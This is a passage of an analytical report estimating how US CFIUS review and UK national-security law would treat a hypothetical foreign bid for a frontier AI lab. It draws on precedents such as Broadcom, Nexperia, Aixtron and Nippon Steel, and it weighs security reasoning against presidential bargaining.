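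The outcome is most uncertain for a fund that gets, say, 40 percent of its money from one investor in an allied country. CFIUS has published no percentage at which a passive investment counts as control, and would look at what the investor could do in practice. If the investor could dismiss the managers or refuse to finance particular purchases, CFIUS would probably treat the fund as foreign.

#### A bidder that moves to the United States

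Broadcom bought three large American companies after its move, and no president intervened. The invented bidder has no controlling shareholder either, so a completed move would probably take it outside Section 721. But if it announced its bid before moving, CFIUS could freeze the move, as it tried to do with Broadcom, and the chance of failure would return to about 90 percent.

Moving would not remove the Chinese partners. Officials who still worried about them would have to rely on export controls, defense contracts or competition law. The government could, for example, forbid the new owner from sharing the lab's technology with its foreign staff. That would make the purchase less valuable without prohibiting it, so the table still lists a one-in-four chance that the government stops the bid.

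A bidder with a controlling foreign parent would gain nothing by moving, just as HieFo gained nothing from its Delaware registration.

#### A lab based in Britain

A British board has fewer ways to resist because the UK's Takeover Code normally bars it from using a poison pill or otherwise frustrating an offer unless shareholders agree. The government's powers would therefore matter more. A minister could take up to 105 working days, or about five months, to decide.

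Nexperia's purchase of Newport is the closest case, but Nexperia had a Chinese owner, whereas the hypothetical bidder only has Chinese partners. British law also requires stronger evidence of a risk than American law does. When the American company Vishay later bought Newport, Britain cleared the sale with one narrow condition. Conditional approval is therefore a realistic outcome for an allied buyer that gives up its Chinese partnerships.

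The US government would probably get involved too. Members of Congress lobbied against Nexperia's purchase of a Welsh factory that made fairly ordinary chips, and they would care more about a frontier lab. If the lab had an important research office in the United States, the president could block the purchase of that office, as Obama did with Aixtron's US business.

### Do politics and bargaining decide?

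All of these estimates are based on the assumption that officials mainly care about security and follow roughly the same reasoning from case to case. That assumption is open to serious doubt, because the president needs very little evidence to block a bid, courts will not review the finding, and a later president can reverse the decision. With so few legal limits, the outcome may depend on what the bidder can offer and what the president wants at the time.

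The US Steel case is good evidence for this view. Biden prohibited Nippon Steel's bid, and Trump approved it in return for a golden share and promises of investment, although the buyer's nationality and the steel mills' importance to the country had not changed. In 2018, Svor and colleagues told companies to expect CFIUS to serve the Trump administration's "America First" trade policy. The DP World case also supports this view, since CFIUS had found no unresolved security problem before Congress objected.

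A bidder for a lab could offer a president far more than Nippon Steel did. It might promise $100 billion of American data centers, a golden share and a fixed number of jobs. It might also appeal to an administration that had quarreled with the lab's managers, as the Trump administration did with Anthropic.

But bargaining has a poor record in the chip cases. Trump blocked both the Lattice and Broadcom deals, even though Lattice promised new jobs and Broadcom promised a training fund for engineers. This suggests that a generous offer is not usually enough.

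Bargaining probably matters most when the buyer comes from an allied country and the government can see whether it keeps its promises. The government could count a lab's data centers and jobs, but checking who had learned the training methods would be much harder. Most of the invented bidder's 10 percent chance of success therefore comes from a political bargain. If the bidder gave up its Chinese partners and most of its debt before bidding, the chance of the government stopping it might fall to about 65 percent, and negotiation would then have much more influence on the result.

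Politics could also harm the lab without helping the foreign bidder. A president might block the bid and encourage a favored American company to buy the lab instead. The lab's directors, having used CFIUS to stop the foreign bid, would then end up with an unwanted owner anyway, and foreign investment law would not protect them from an American buyer.
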